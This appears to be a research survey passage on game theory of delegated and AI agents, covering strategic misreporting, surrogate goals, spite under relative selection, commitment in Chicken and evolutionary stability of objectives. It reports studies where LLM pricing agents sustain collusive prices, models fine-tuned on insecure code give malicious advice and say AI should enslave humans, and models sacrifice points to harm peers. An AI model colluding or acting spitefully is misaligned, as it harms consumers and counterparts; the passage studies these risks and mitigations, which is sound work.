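Misreporting doesn't always leave users worse off. Kolumbus and Nisan describe a game in which one player has an action that is best whatever the other player does. That player's user earns 2 if both users tell the truth. By overstating the value of the other action, the user can make their agent play it often enough to change what the opposing agent learns. When both users misreport strategically, their earnings approach 3 and 4, and both do better than if they had reported honestly. In a variant of matching pennies, where one player wants the two choices to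 match and the other wants them to differ, both users have reason to misreport, but in equilibrium they earn the same as they would with honest reports, 1/5 and 1/3.

Auctions are a more practical example. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid, and a person bidding directly does best to bid what the item is worth to them. In a companion study, Kolumbus and Nisan found that people who use learning agents in these auctions have an incentive to misstate their values to the agents. They also found that in first-price auctions, where people bidding directly normally bid below their true value, users prefer to tell their agents the truth.

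### Strategic instructions for language-model agents

A developer may also want to protect itself from threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising unless Bob leaves a local market. Bob could instruct his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about the advertising. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way. If Bob's agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob suffers no harm. Bob himself doesn't care about burnt money and gives his agent this *surrogate goal* only because of its effect on Alice.

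Unlike a sales bonus, a surrogate goal doesn't make the other side worse off. But it has to be credible, and the agent has to respond to surrogate threats as it would to ordinary ones. Oesterheld and colleagues tested ways to make a model respond this way in 101 scenarios. Fine-tuning worked much better than simply prompting the model to adopt the goal. So did a three-step procedure in which a model detects a surrogate threat, translates it into the ordinary threat, and then responds to the translation in a fresh context. This procedure also had the fewest side effects on other behaviour. The tests measured how the agent responds to threats, but not whether a real threatener would believe in the goal and switch to the harmless surrogate threat.

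*Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) treats the choice of pricing agent as a game of its own. Each player picks a type of pretrained pricing policy and a rule for adapting it during play. When the sellers had equal costs, every family of algorithms tested, including language models, had at least one equilibrium in which prices stayed above the competitive level. Unequal costs largely suppressed this outcome for agents trained by Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning.

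Developers can get a strategic effect without changing the objective. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) models two firms whose algorithms always end up charging the low, competitive price, and the firms choose only how fast the algorithms learn. If a firm has a stronger incentive to undercut when its rival's price is high, it always gains by learning faster, because the rival's price then falls more slowly. If the incentive is stronger when the rival's price is already low, faster learning makes the rival's price fall faster too, and both firms may prefer slower algorithms. In one example, a firm whose rival learns at rate 1 does best with a rate of about 0.91.

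With language models, a small change of wording may also have a large effect. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with pairs of sellers running on GPT-4. Two prompts both told the agents to maximise long-run profit and differed only in their final phrases, yet the experimenters concluded that such innocuous-looking language can substantially change market outcomes. In Project Deal, by contrast, an instruction to bargain hard had no significant effect on prices. A developer who picks an objective for its effect on rivals therefore needs to know whether changing the agent's instructions will change the outcome.

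Rewriting a prompt to raise profits doesn't have to change its stated goal. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) includes a prompt from the first round of rewriting that tells the agent to optimise profit, "not revenue or share". The rest of the prompt is advice on how to explore prices and where to set them relative to competitors.

The delegation models also assume that the delegates reach an equilibrium given their objectives, but language models may not. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), an agent facing a rival that always played the equilibrium quantity gradually came to play that quantity too, but two language-model agents facing each other kept prices above equilibrium. An owner who expected these agents to behave like Fershtman and Judd's managers would have misjudged the effect of a sales bonus.

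Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that how a seller deploys a model can determine which of these patterns appears. Agents that saw the raw price history, including the rival's prices, and posted one price each period could keep prices high against each other. Agents that saw only summaries and periodically issued a probability distribution over prices moved towards the competitive price when they faced each other. The researchers conclude that an auditor can't predict prices from the prompt and the underlying model alone, and a rival agent that reads the prompt faces the same difficulty.

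## Why selection on relative success favours spite

So far, spite has helped an agent because other agents could see it and gave way. Spite can also help when nobody sees it, if an agent's objective is copied only when the agent outscores others. Lowering a competitor's score then helps as much as raising one's own.

Suppose both firms in the two-firm market bring 1/3 and earn 0.111 each. One firm then raises its quantity to 1/2, while its rival, unaware of the change, still brings 1/3. The profit per unit falls to 1/6, so the first firm earns 0.083 and the rival 0.056. The first firm has lost a quarter of its earnings, but it now earns more than its rival, so anyone who copies the better performer will copy the firm that brought 1/2.

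### The effect of population size

The usual test of evolutionary stability doesn't detect this effect because it assumes a population so large that a rare mutant doesn't change the residents' average payoff. *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* (Schaffer, 1988) extended the test to small populations.

Take N agents and pair them at random. One mutant chooses x and everyone else chooses y. Write u(x, y) for what an agent earns when it chooses x and its partner chooses y. The mutant always meets a resident, so it earns u(x, y). Each resident has a 1 in N − 1 chance of meeting the mutant, so residents earn on average

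u(y, x)/(N − 1) + u(y, y)(N − 2)/(N − 1)

The mutant spreads if it earns more than this. Its choice of x has no effect on the second term, so the mutant with the largest lead over the residents is the one that maximises

u(x, y) − u(y, x)/(N − 1)

In a population of N agents, an agent that maximises its relative success puts a weight of −1/(N − 1) on its partner's payoff. A population is stable when everyone acts as such an agent would, because no mutant can then earn more than the others.

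In the two-firm market, agents with weight α settle on a quantity of 1/(3 + α) each, which gives the following values.

| Agents in the population | Weight on the partner | Quantity each | Earnings each | Loss compared with egoists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 0.500 | 0 | 100% |
| 3 | −0.50 | 0.400 | 0.080 | 28% |
| 4 | −0.33 | 0.375 | 0.094 | 16% |
| 10 | −0.11 | 0.346 | 0.107 | 4% |
| 20 | −0.05 | 0.339 | 0.109 | 2% |

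With two agents, both earn nothing, and neither can get ahead of the other by producing less. An agent that cut its quantity to 1/4 would earn 0.0625, but its rival would earn 0.125. With 20 agents, spite almost disappears, because harming one partner barely lowers the average earnings of an agent's 19 competitors.

According to *An evolutionarily stable strategy approach to indiscriminate spite*, a 1979 letter to *Nature*, W. D. Hamilton predicted that spite may evolve if individuals show it only towards others who are less related to them than average. A lone mutant in a small population of N individuals meets only such partners, because it makes up 1/N of the population but can't meet itself.

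Selection on relative success, unlike visibility, favours spite whether actions are strategic substitutes or complements. In the base game with κ = 0.5, each agent's effort helps the other. Two agents selected on relative success each choose an effort of 1/2 and earn 0.375, whereas two egoists would each earn 0.444.

If objectives are also visible, the two pressures can oppose each other. If one agent in a population of five egoists with κ = 0.5 becomes slightly altruistic, and so raises its effort by a small amount d, its partner responds by doing more, which earns the altruist about 0.083d. The partner gains about 0.333d from the altruist's extra effort, which raises the average payoff of the other four agents by about 0.083d too. The altruist therefore gains no advantage over them, and egoism is stable. Selection favours spite in populations of fewer than five agents and altruism in populations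 of more than five.

In *Evolutionary determinants of war*, Konrad and Morath (2013) applied Schaffer's test to small groups, such as the countries of one region, that can divide a resource peacefully or fight over it. They found that players with evolutionarily stable preferences reject some peaceful divisions that players in a Nash equilibrium would accept.

### Copying the most successful firm

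The formula assumes that agents meet in pairs. When they all compete in a single market, a larger population doesn't weaken the effect in the same way, because a firm that floods the market harms every competitor at once.

Vega-Redondo (1997), in *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, studied firms that imitate success instead of calculating which quantity would maximise their profit. In the economist Burkhard Schipper's description, some firms keep their old quantity each round, while the others copy the quantity that one of the most successful firms produced in the previous round. Firms also occasionally make mistakes. In the long run, identical firms reach the *Walrasian* outcome, in which the price equals the cost of producing one more unit.

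An example with four firms shows why. The profit per unit is again 1 minus the total quantity. Four egoists bring 0.2 each and earn 0.04 each. If one of them brings 0.25 by mistake, the profit per unit drops from 0.2 to 0.15. That firm now earns 0.0375, which is less than before but more than the 0.03 each of the others earns. The others therefore copy it, and once all four bring 0.25, none of them makes a profit.

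If one firm mistakenly goes back to 0.2, it earns 0.01 while the three that still bring 0.25 earn 0.0125 each, so nobody copies it. As long as units sell at a profit, the firm that sells the most earns the most, so imitators keep increasing their quantities until the profit is gone. Their rule for copying has the same effect as spite, even though none of these firms wants its competitors to lose.

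The result depends on the firms having identical costs. Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010), in *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior*, showed that with even the slightest difference in costs, every outcome in which all firms choose the same quantity occurs some of the time in the long run. This is because a firm with lower costs can cut its quantity a little and still be the most successful, and others then copy the cut. But when the researchers tested this in laboratory markets, the Walrasian outcome still predicted behaviour well. Friedman, Huck and colleagues also note that imitation has described laboratory behaviour well when players see each other's quantities and profits but don't know how the market works.

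Whether spite spreads also depends on whom firms copy. Suppose there are many separate markets with four firms each, and firms copy successful firms only from markets other than their own. The firm that brings 0.25 by mistake earns 0.0375, but firms in undisturbed markets earn 0.04, so its quantity doesn't spread. Harming its rivals no longer helps the firm, because nobody compares it with them.

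Selection can also favour spite in a large population. If owners compare only the two agents in each match and copy the winner, each agent has one competitor even in a population of a million, so selection favours as much spite as it would in a population of two. Selection for spite therefore depends on how many agents each agent competes with for copies, and on how many of those competitors it can harm.

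### Tournaments that reward rank

Researchers often use tournaments to find good strategies for games that mix conflict and cooperation. The best-known example is Robert Axelrod's competitions for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which made "tit for tat" famous. Caspar Oesterheld argues in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* that such tournaments reward spite when they give prizes or prestige for rank.

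In one thought experiment, a tournament player occasionally gets the chance to make an opponent lose 100 points. The player neither gains nor loses points by doing this, and the opponent doesn't notice. A player who wants points has no reason to do it, but one who wants a high rank always should, because the opponent may fall below them. Such a player would even give up a few points for the chance.

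The organisers could avoid this by paying participants in proportion to their points. Oesterheld considers that impractical, partly because it would pay people just for entering, and partly because organisers can't control who gets the prestige. He instead proposes splitting the participants into two groups. Every strategy in group A plays every strategy in group B, and the organisers rank each group separately. No strategy then competes for rank with its opponents, so it gains nothing by harming them.

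The split roughly halves the number of opponents each strategy faces, which makes the results less reliable. Outsiders could also combine the two rankings, or run the published strategies against each other in a single group, and participants who care about that unofficial ranking would again have a reason to be spiteful. The organisers could publish less information, but if they published only ranks, nobody could tell a narrow win from a wide one.

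Oesterheld guesses that spite matters little in simple Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments, which offer no way to hurt an opponent at a small loss to oneself, and expects it to matter more in complex games. Like Schaffer's formula, his argument implies that the incentive for spite weakens as the number of participants grows. But if only two participants have a realistic chance of winning and can recognise each other, their match is effectively zero-sum (one side's gain is the other's loss), however many others enter.

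The same reasoning applies to training. Ranking agents encourages spite when a developer lets them negotiate or compete with each other and then keeps those that scored highest in the same matches, because the agents can affect each other's scores. Sampling several answers to a maths problem and reinforcing the better ones does not encourage spite, because one answer can't make the others worse.

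### How AI systems could become spiteful

Relative selection is one of four possible sources of spite that Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, identify. They count an agent as spiteful even if it wants to frustrate others only under some conditions, which covers three kinds of motive:

- *Generalised spite* is a desire to frustrate others in general. An unconditional desire to impose large costs on others is rare in humans.
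- *Vengefulness* is a desire to harm those who have wronged the agent or broken a norm. An agent that punishes only to deter future wrongs is not vengeful in this sense.
- *Group-specific spite* is a desire to harm members of a particular group. Training could produce it if teams of agents compete for scarce resources, or if developers select teams by how they compare with other teams.

A spiteful objective may serve as a commitment device, as when a firm's visible spite makes its rival sell less. It may also be a direct proxy for reward. If the developer selects the agent with the highest score, an agent can improve its chance of being selected by harming the others, even if they never learn its objective.

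Third, an AI system may *learn spite from human behaviour*. A model that imitates people who retaliate even when retaliating doesn't benefit them may learn to value retaliation. People in negotiations also tend to overestimate how much their interests conflict, and a model could pick up this habit.

Finally, spite may result from *faulty generalisation*. Suppose agents learn to cooperate in training because each would punish a single betrayal forever. No one betrays anyone, so no agent ever carries out the punishment, and training never corrects its excessive harshness. After deployment, another agent's mistake could trigger the punishment for the first time.

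Macé and colleagues worry about spite mainly because it makes destructive conflict more likely. An agent that values its opponent's losses is less deterred by a fight that destroys resources on both sides, and finds winning more rewarding. They also expect objectives to outlast other features of an agent's behaviour, because agents generally try to preserve their goals. Reducing spite might therefore help even if developers fail to give a system the goals they intended.

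### What developers could change

One proposal is to select agents on absolute instead of relative performance. This removes the direct reward for harming others, but a developer that can keep only a few agents still has to compare them. It could keep every agent that passes a fixed score, or use Oesterheld's two groups.

Absolute scores don't remove the advantage that visible spite has in games with strategic substitutes, so Macé and colleagues also suggest removing such games from training. That could be a large loss, since these games include ordinary markets in which firms choose quantities.

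They also suggest replacing some zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills. In a zero-sum game, the other agent's payoff is uⱼ = −uᵢ, so the objective uᵢ + αuⱼ becomes (1 − α)uᵢ. An egoist, a spiteful agent and an altruist with α below 1 therefore all want the same outcomes. Zero-sum training doesn't favour spite over egoism, but it can't correct spite either, and the difference would show only in a game where both sides could gain.

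Some recent methods for training language models increase their use of zero-sum games. *SPIRAL* (2025) trains models to reason by having them play such games against themselves, and *GameSmith* (2026) scales up this kind of training with artificially generated games. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) cites several results in which such self-play strengthened reasoning. MARSHAL, one of the methods it describes, also uses cooperative games, and it improved models' play in games outside the training set. Cooperative tasks may therefore teach some of the same skills, but a developer would need a direct comparison to know what it would lose by dropping the zero-sum games.

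Developers could also filter spiteful examples out of the data that models imitate, or tell the people who provide demonstrations how to behave in conflicts. But a filter that removes only openly spiteful text would miss other data that can make models malicious, such as insecure code. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page summarises experiments in which Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write such code. The models then gave malicious advice and claimed that AI should enslave humans, although the training data contained nothing of the kind. Lulla, Parekh and colleagues (2026) observed a similar spread after training models on a narrow set of items about "Dark Triad" traits (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy).

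The same page describes a newer approach called *inoculation prompting*. During training, the developer adds an instruction explicitly telling the model to show the undesirable trait, then removes the instruction before using the model. Models trained this way show much less of the trait, apparently because the instruction already explains the behaviour, so training puts less pressure on the model's general character to change. The approach has been tested on traits such as broad misalignment and could in principle be used against spite.

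Macé and colleagues are unsure that any of these measures would work on a system that ends up with goals its developers didn't intend. If motives learned early in training persist, developers must be able to predict which motives a training task produces and how these combine into a final goal. If they don't persist, the outcome depends on what the finished training process rewards and which solutions are easiest for a neural network to learn. Reducing the rewards for spite might help in either case, but in different ways.

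### Would a less spiteful agent get worse deals?

Macé and colleagues raise the objection to their own proposals that competitors may offer worse deals to an AI system that shares human values and is perceived as less spiteful. The *ultimatum game* illustrates the danger. One player proposes how to divide $100, and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, in which case both get nothing. A proposer who knows that the other player cares only about money can offer $1. If the proposer knows that the other player would rather have nothing than accept less than $30, the best offer is $30.

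*Ordinaries 13* (Burnham and Phelan, 2023) points out that rejecting a low offer in the ultimatum game fits Hamilton's definition of spite. A responder who rejects an offer of $1 out of $100 loses that dollar and costs the proposer $99. In the first published experiment with this game, in 1982, many people rejected low offers even though they played once and anonymously.

Macé and colleagues reply that the effect on deals is probably small, because other agents will tend to underreact to changes in an AI's spitefulness. Those agents may not know enough about how the AI acquired its preferences, or they may already have committed to a way of bargaining. This reply also weakens one of their reasons for expecting spite. A spiteful objective works as a commitment device only if others react to it, so if they underreact, selection for that kind of spite is also weak. The other three sources of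 spite don't depend on such reactions, so the case for addressing them still stands.

They also expect their measures to matter most when alignment fails. In that case, the agent that gets worse deals wouldn't share human values, so its losses would be less of a concern. But a developer has to decide on these measures before it knows whether its system is aligned.

If others do react, the cost of removing spite depends on the game. In the two-firm market with visible objectives, a developer that alone removed the stable level of spite would lose about 4% of its earnings, although all developers would earn more if every one of them removed it. The loss can be much larger in bargaining, as the difference between $1 and $30 shows. But an agent doesn't need spite to refuse $1, because its owner can instruct it to reject anything below $30.

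Spite that comes from relative selection is easier to give up, because opponents don't see the agent's objective and so can't offer worse terms when it changes. The agent would lose rank but gain money, like the firm that cuts its quantity from 1/2 to 1/4 and earns 0.0625 instead of nothing.

### Tests for spite in language models

To know whether such measures work, developers need a way to detect spite. Macé and colleagues stress that this is difficult because agents should sometimes punish others to deter bad behaviour. An agent that harms another may want the harm itself, or it may want to win, enforce a norm or protect its reputation.

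A good test removes these other reasons. In the experiment reported in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), participants could spend up to 20 of their own tokens to destroy another person's, with five destroyed for each one spent. The instructions stated that participants would gain nothing from doing so. The experiment examined people's attitudes to users of language models, but the same choice could be used to test the models themselves. To separate the three kinds of spite, an experimenter could pair the model first with a partner that has done nothing to it, then with one that has cheated it and that it will never meet again, and finally with one that belongs to a rival group.

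Published tests of language models mostly don't rule out explanations other than spite. In *neuralFOMO*, Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025) had eight models choose between ways of allocating points to themselves and another model. In one set of options, A gave the model 5 points and its peer 7, while B gave them 4 and 2. An agent that maximises uᵢ + αuⱼ chooses B only if α is below −0.2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral-Small consistently chose B. However, Mistral-Small justified its choice as fair, and the researchers rated it the most cooperative of the eight.

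Other models went further. In a second set of options, the payoffs ranged from 5 points for the model and 7 for its peer to −1 for the model and −6 for its peer. Llama-4-Maverick moved towards options that heavily penalised its peer, even when this lowered its own score. A Qwen model gave up four points to lower its opponent's score after an aggressive move. But the prompt presented the task as an evaluation and told each model whether it was ahead or behind. A model that treats winning as its job will lower a rival's score even if it doesn't value the rival's loss for its own sake. The researchers also gave the models questionnaires about envy, but acknowledge that models may report emotions they don't have.

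Experiments comparing how often language models and people punish have produced conflicting results. In *Outraged AI* (2025), a player divided 30 points between itself and another, and an observer could spend up to 9 of its own 10 points to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. Language models punished unfair divisions more often than people did and paid less attention to the points they would lose. In the public goods games of *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), people punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave, while the models' ratios ranged from 0 to 0.88. The observers in *Outraged AI* could punish or accept but not reward, which may explain part of the difference. Neither result shows spite, since punishing unfair players or free riders can also enforce a norm.

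Punishing those who contribute the most is harder to explain as norm enforcement. In a working draft, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had groups of four Qwen 2.5 agents contribute to a common pot over ten rounds. The agents often punished high contributors, and not in retaliation for earlier punishment. But the pattern changed with model size and prompt wording, so it may reflect confusion about the game more than a stable motive.

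Some methods can't detect general spite. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), a model could give up 6 points to remove 30 from its partner, but only after learning that the partner had failed to share, so the test measures retaliation. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates several preferences from a model's choices, but restricts the altruism parameter to values between 0 and 1, so it can't be negative. Its separate inequality parameter can represent a wish to widen a gap, but not a willingness to lower the partner's payoff regardless of who is ahead.

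*CoopEval* (2026) uses a language model to classify the reasons that AI players give for their choices, and one category is the desire to earn more than the other player. If these reasons are honest, they could help to distinguish competitiveness from spite when combined with a choice that cannot improve the player's rank.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Measurement Research Agenda* describes plans to measure tendencies to make large threats, escalate conflicts and punish harshly. Its newer *Model Persona Research Agenda* gives more weight to spitefulness and sadism, and to understanding how training produces such traits and how developers can steer training away from them.

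## Visible commitments to a fixed action

A spiteful firm gains when its rival can see that it won't back down. An agent that doesn't care about its rival can gain in the same way if others know that it can't back down. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagined a man who would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and a seller who knows this. The buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000. Buying the house for $16,500 would then cost him $21,500, so he would rather go without it. If the seller sees the bet and prefers $16,000 to no sale, the buyer gets the house for $16,000.

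The buyer has changed his own incentives in full view of the seller, without deceiving anyone, and the seller must now choose between $16,000 and nothing. Schelling concluded that intelligence, wealth and freedom to adjust can be handicaps in bargaining, because they lead the other side to expect a concession.

The trick fails if someone can undo the commitment. For example, the seller could offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet. Schelling therefore also considered delegates whose instructions are visible and hard to change, such as a messenger the sender can't reach before the deadline.

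Schelling also imagined a population in which some people belong to a cult that treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding, and everyone knows who belongs. Members have the advantage because they can make a final offer, while anyone else who names a price is only bargaining. The essay became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that he had the idea in graduate school and then kept seeing it during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

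### Emotions as commitments

People's tastes and emotions may bind them to an action without a bet or an oath. *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (Frank, 1987) models tastes that lead people to take actions that would otherwise look unattractive when the time comes. A blush that reveals a lie is embarrassing in the moment, but others find it easier to trust someone they know blushes when lying. *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012) summarises the version of the theory in Frank's later book, in which guilt keeps people from cheating when cheating would benefit them, and anger makes them punish cheats even when they lose more than they gain by it.

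Such commitments can help both sides. Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* retells Schelling's story of a kidnapper who wants to free his victim but fears she will go to the police. She promises not to, but he can't believe her, because she would lose nothing by breaking her promise. If he could see that guilt would make her keep it, he could let her go.

A variant of the ultimatum game provides some evidence that emotions work like this. In this variant, a responder who rejects an offer gets nothing, but the proposer keeps their share. According to *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment*, 30–40% of responders still rejected unfair offers, compared with 60–70% in the standard game. The rate was similar when responders couldn't communicate their anger to the proposer. Rejections in that case could not punish or teach anyone, so the disposition to reject unfair offers seems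 to operate even where it is useless, as a real commitment would. But the experiment can't show whether people have this disposition because it once deterred others.

Ross and Dumouchel (2004), in *Emotions as Strategic Signals*, reject the game theory behind Frank's account. They argue that it amounts to David Gauthier's "constrained maximisation", in which a rational agent keeps to a cooperative plan even though it would gain more by breaking it, and that critics have refuted this idea. Their objection applies to an agent that still prefers to break its promise when the time comes. The indirect evolutionary approach avoids it by making guilt or anger part of the agent's objective, so that the agent prefers to keep its promise or carry out its threat. *Credible Threats* (2025) notes that Schelling took the power to commit for granted, and it also uses emotion to explain commitment, attributing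 the credibility of threats to the threatener's anger and frustration.

### How committed agents spread in a game of Chicken

Two drivers meet on a road wide enough for only one, and each can yield or insist. If both yield, each earns 3. If only one insists, that driver earns 4 and the other earns 1. If both insist, they clash and earn nothing.

A flexible agent does whatever earns it the most, given what it expects the other to do. Suppose two flexible agents meet and have no way to settle who should yield. If the other yields with probability q, an agent earns

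- 3q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 2q by yielding
- 4q by insisting

In the equilibrium where both agents use the same strategy, each chooses at random. An agent will do this only if it expects to earn the same from either choice, which requires q = 1/2. Each agent then earns 2 on average, and they clash in a quarter of their meetings.

Now add agents that always insist, and that everyone can recognise. A flexible agent that meets one can earn 1 by yielding or nothing by insisting, so it yields and the committed agent earns 4. Two committed agents always clash. If committed agents make up a share x of the population and agents meet at random, the average earnings are

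- 4(1 − x) + 0x = 4 − 4x for a committed agent
- 2(1 − x) + 1x = 2 − x for a flexible agent

A rare committed agent therefore earns twice as much as a flexible one. Its advantage shrinks as the committed share x grows and disappears when 4 − 4x = 2 − x, which gives x = 2/3. Beyond that point flexible agents earn more, so the population settles with two thirds of agents committed.

| Share of committed agents | A committed agent earns | A flexible agent earns | Population average | Meetings that end in a clash |
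|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 25% |
| 1/3 | 2.67 | 1.67 | 2.00 | 22% |
| 2/3 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 47% |
| Almost all | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 100% |

Average earnings do not fall below their starting level of 2 until committed agents exceed one third of the population. A committed agent and a flexible one never clash, and they earn 5 between them, whereas two flexible agents earn 4 on average. The losses come from meetings between two committed agents, which always end in a clash. At x = 2/3, these are 4/9 of all meetings, or 44.4%. Meetings between two flexible agents are another 1/9, and a quarter of them end in a clash, which adds 2.8 percentage points. In total, about 47% of meetings end in a clash, and average earnings are 4/3.

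Flexible agents can't prevent this by coordinating better among themselves. Suppose two flexible agents toss a coin to decide who yields when they meet, so they never clash and earn 2.5 each on average. Committed agents still spread until they make up 60% of the population. Clashes then occur in 36% of meetings, and everyone earns 1.6 on average.

In Chicken, spite can have the same effect as a commitment to insist. If the other driver insists, an agent with weight α on the other's payoff values yielding at 1 + 4α and clashing at 0. With α below −1/4, it prefers to clash. It also prefers to insist if the other yields, so it always insists, and anyone who can see its objective will treat it as committed. For this reason, Macé and colleagues count Chicken among the training games that could favour spite.

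### Ignoring the other's commitment

A commitment works only on agents that respond to it. Schelling observed that someone who expects a threat can protect himself by appearing too obstinate to heed it or unable to understand it, and that genuine obstinacy or ignorance may be best because it is more convincing. But the other side must learn of his obstinacy or ignorance before it commits itself, because a driver who ignores an opponent that can no longer stop will crash.

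Suppose every agent in a population plays Chicken by tossing a coin, insisting half the time regardless of what it sees in its opponent. A new agent committed to insisting earns 2 on average against them, the same as they earn against each other. Against another committed agent, it earns 0 while a coin-tosser earns 0.5, so committed agents can't spread.

However, this protection puts each coin-tosser at a disadvantage. A flexible agent earns 1 against a committed agent, twice as much as a coin-tosser does, and it does just as well as a coin-tosser against everyone else. If mutation keeps producing a few committed agents, flexible agents will slowly replace the coin-tossers, and then committed agents can spread again.

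In the two-firm market, a firm can earn slightly more by ignoring its rival's objective. An egoist that gives way to a firm with the stable spiteful weight earns 0.090, while a firm that always brings 1/3 earns 0.093 against the same rival. The spiteful firm sees that it can't push this firm back, so it brings 0.389 instead of 0.4 and earns 0.108. Spite no longer raises its profit, since each firm would earn 0.111 if both brought 1/3.

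### Objectives against fixed actions

DiGiovanni and colleagues examined what happens to altruism and spite when agents can refuse to respond in this way. To the optimising agents of earlier models they added *fixed-action strategies*, which play the same action whatever the other agent's objective is, and the other agent knows that action in advance. An optimising agent plays its best reply to a fixed action, and two optimising agents reach a Nash equilibrium.

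Their first proposition covers symmetric two-player games that meet three conditions:

- Two optimisers have exactly one equilibrium, whatever their weights.
- Every action has exactly one best reply, whatever the replying agent's weight.
- An agent could end up taking any given action against an optimiser if it had the right weight.

The base game satisfies these conditions, apart from a minor exception to the third that doesn't affect the result. Chicken doesn't satisfy them, because two flexible drivers have more than one equilibrium. The proposition therefore doesn't determine what happens in that game.

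By Proposition 1, two kinds of strategy are *neutrally stable*, meaning that a rare newcomer can do as well as the residents but not better. One is to play the fixed action that egoists would choose in equilibrium (1/3 in the two-firm market). The other is to optimise with a weight that was already stable before fixed actions were allowed (−1/3 in that market). Neither is evolutionarily stable, because some newcomers do as well as the residents and selection doesn't remove them.

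In a market where every firm brings 1/3 regardless of its rival, an optimising egoist also brings 1/3 and earns the same 0.111 in every meeting. Egoists can therefore become common by chance, and a spiteful firm then has rivals it can push into bringing less.

Newcomers can also enter a spiteful population. Firms with a weight of −1/3 each bring 0.375 and earn 0.094. A firm that always brings 0.375 also earns 0.094, both against them and against its own kind. No other fixed quantity does better, because the residents respond to it as they would to an optimiser that brings the same quantity, and their weight was already the most successful one against such opponents. But if firms that always bring 0.375 take over by chance, an egoist can exploit them by bringing 0.3125, the best reply to 0.375, and earn 0.098.

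The stable weight therefore no longer predicts a single outcome. The payoffs alone don't determine whether a market consists of spiteful optimisers or of firms that act like egoists without looking at each other.

### A small cost of optimising

Working out a best reply takes more computation than always playing the same action, so DiGiovanni and colleagues then subtracted a small penalty from the fitness of every optimiser. Proposition 2 shows that with any such penalty, however small, the only stable strategy in a single game is to always play the base game's ordinary equilibrium action. This result holds without the third condition above.

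The cost breaks the ties from Proposition 1. Among spiteful optimisers, a firm that always brings 0.375 now earns slightly more than the residents, because it gets the same payoffs without paying for the computation. This firm can't become the stable norm either, because a firm that always brings 0.3125 does better against it. In a population that always brings 1/3, an optimiser can earn at most 0.111 minus its cost, so it dies out. According to DiGiovanni and colleagues, agents that recognise their own kind by a secret handshake would have an even higher complexity cost and couldn't invade either.

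Proposition 2 identifies the only state in which the population can stop changing, but it doesn't prove that the population reaches that state or show how long that would take. Selection is also very weak when the cost of optimising is very small. If optimising costs a millionth of an agent's earnings, spiteful optimisers could persist for a long time before lower-cost imitators replace them.

The result also reverses the apparent advantage of visible objectives. The indirect approach explained altruism and spite by their effect on how others act. But in a single game, an agent does better to commit to a fixed action than to calculate its best response, and other agents' objectives can't influence an agent that has done so. To explain why agents would be altruistic or spiteful, DiGiovanni and colleagues looked at agents that play more than one game.

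### Simulations with two games

A fixed action that suits one game may be wrong for another, so an agent that relies on fixed actions needs a separate number for each game. An optimiser can use one weight for all of them. DiGiovanni and colleagues penalised every agent for each different number, or *parameter*, that its strategy used. An agent with a different fixed action for each of two games received two parameter penalties, while an optimiser received one, plus a penalty of 0.00001 for optimising.

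Each simulation mixed two versions of the base game, began with 10 agents with random strategies, and ran for 30 rounds. In each round, every agent picked another agent at random and switched to the strategy that would do best against it, after costs. Each agent had at most a 1% chance of switching to a random strategy instead, and this chance fell to zero after round 20.

In one set of runs, half of the games had κ = 0.001, so the agents barely affected each other. The other half had a second κ, between −0.9 and 0.9. With a penalty of 0.001 per parameter, the population nearly always settled on a single weight: spiteful when the second κ was clearly negative, altruistic when it was clearly positive, and about zero when it was between −0.1 and 0.1. When the second κ was −0.01, the two games were so similar that agents used one fixed action for both.

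As in the runs with κ = −0.75 described earlier, a minority of strongly competitive games was enough to make the population spiteful. In a game with κ near zero, an agent's action hardly affects the other agent, so spite barely changes its behaviour or lowers its payoff. The strongly competitive game therefore determines the weight, even if agents rarely play it. But when only one game in 20,000 was strongly competitive, agents went back to a single fixed action.

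Another set of runs mixed games with κ = −0.5 and κ = 0.5 and varied the penalty per parameter. With no penalty, most populations played the ordinary equilibrium action in each game, and total earnings were close to the lowest in the experiment. At intermediate penalties, populations kept switching between egoistic optimisers and fixed replies to them. At 0.0015 per parameter, every population settled on optimisers with a general weight. Total earnings were then highest when at most half of the games had κ = −0.5, because the agents became altruistic. When 90% of the games had κ = −0.5, earnings were nearly at their lowest. A general objective can therefore make a population better or worse off than separate fixed rules, depending on which games the population plays.

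These simulations are small and highly stylised, with ten agents and two versions of one formula. The main runs set the cost per parameter to roughly the lowest value at which optimisers almost always won. They show that a high enough cost can bring general objectives back, but not that real agents face such a cost. The cost of 0.0015 per parameter is under 1% of what egoists earn with κ = −0.5, but 150 times the cost of optimising.

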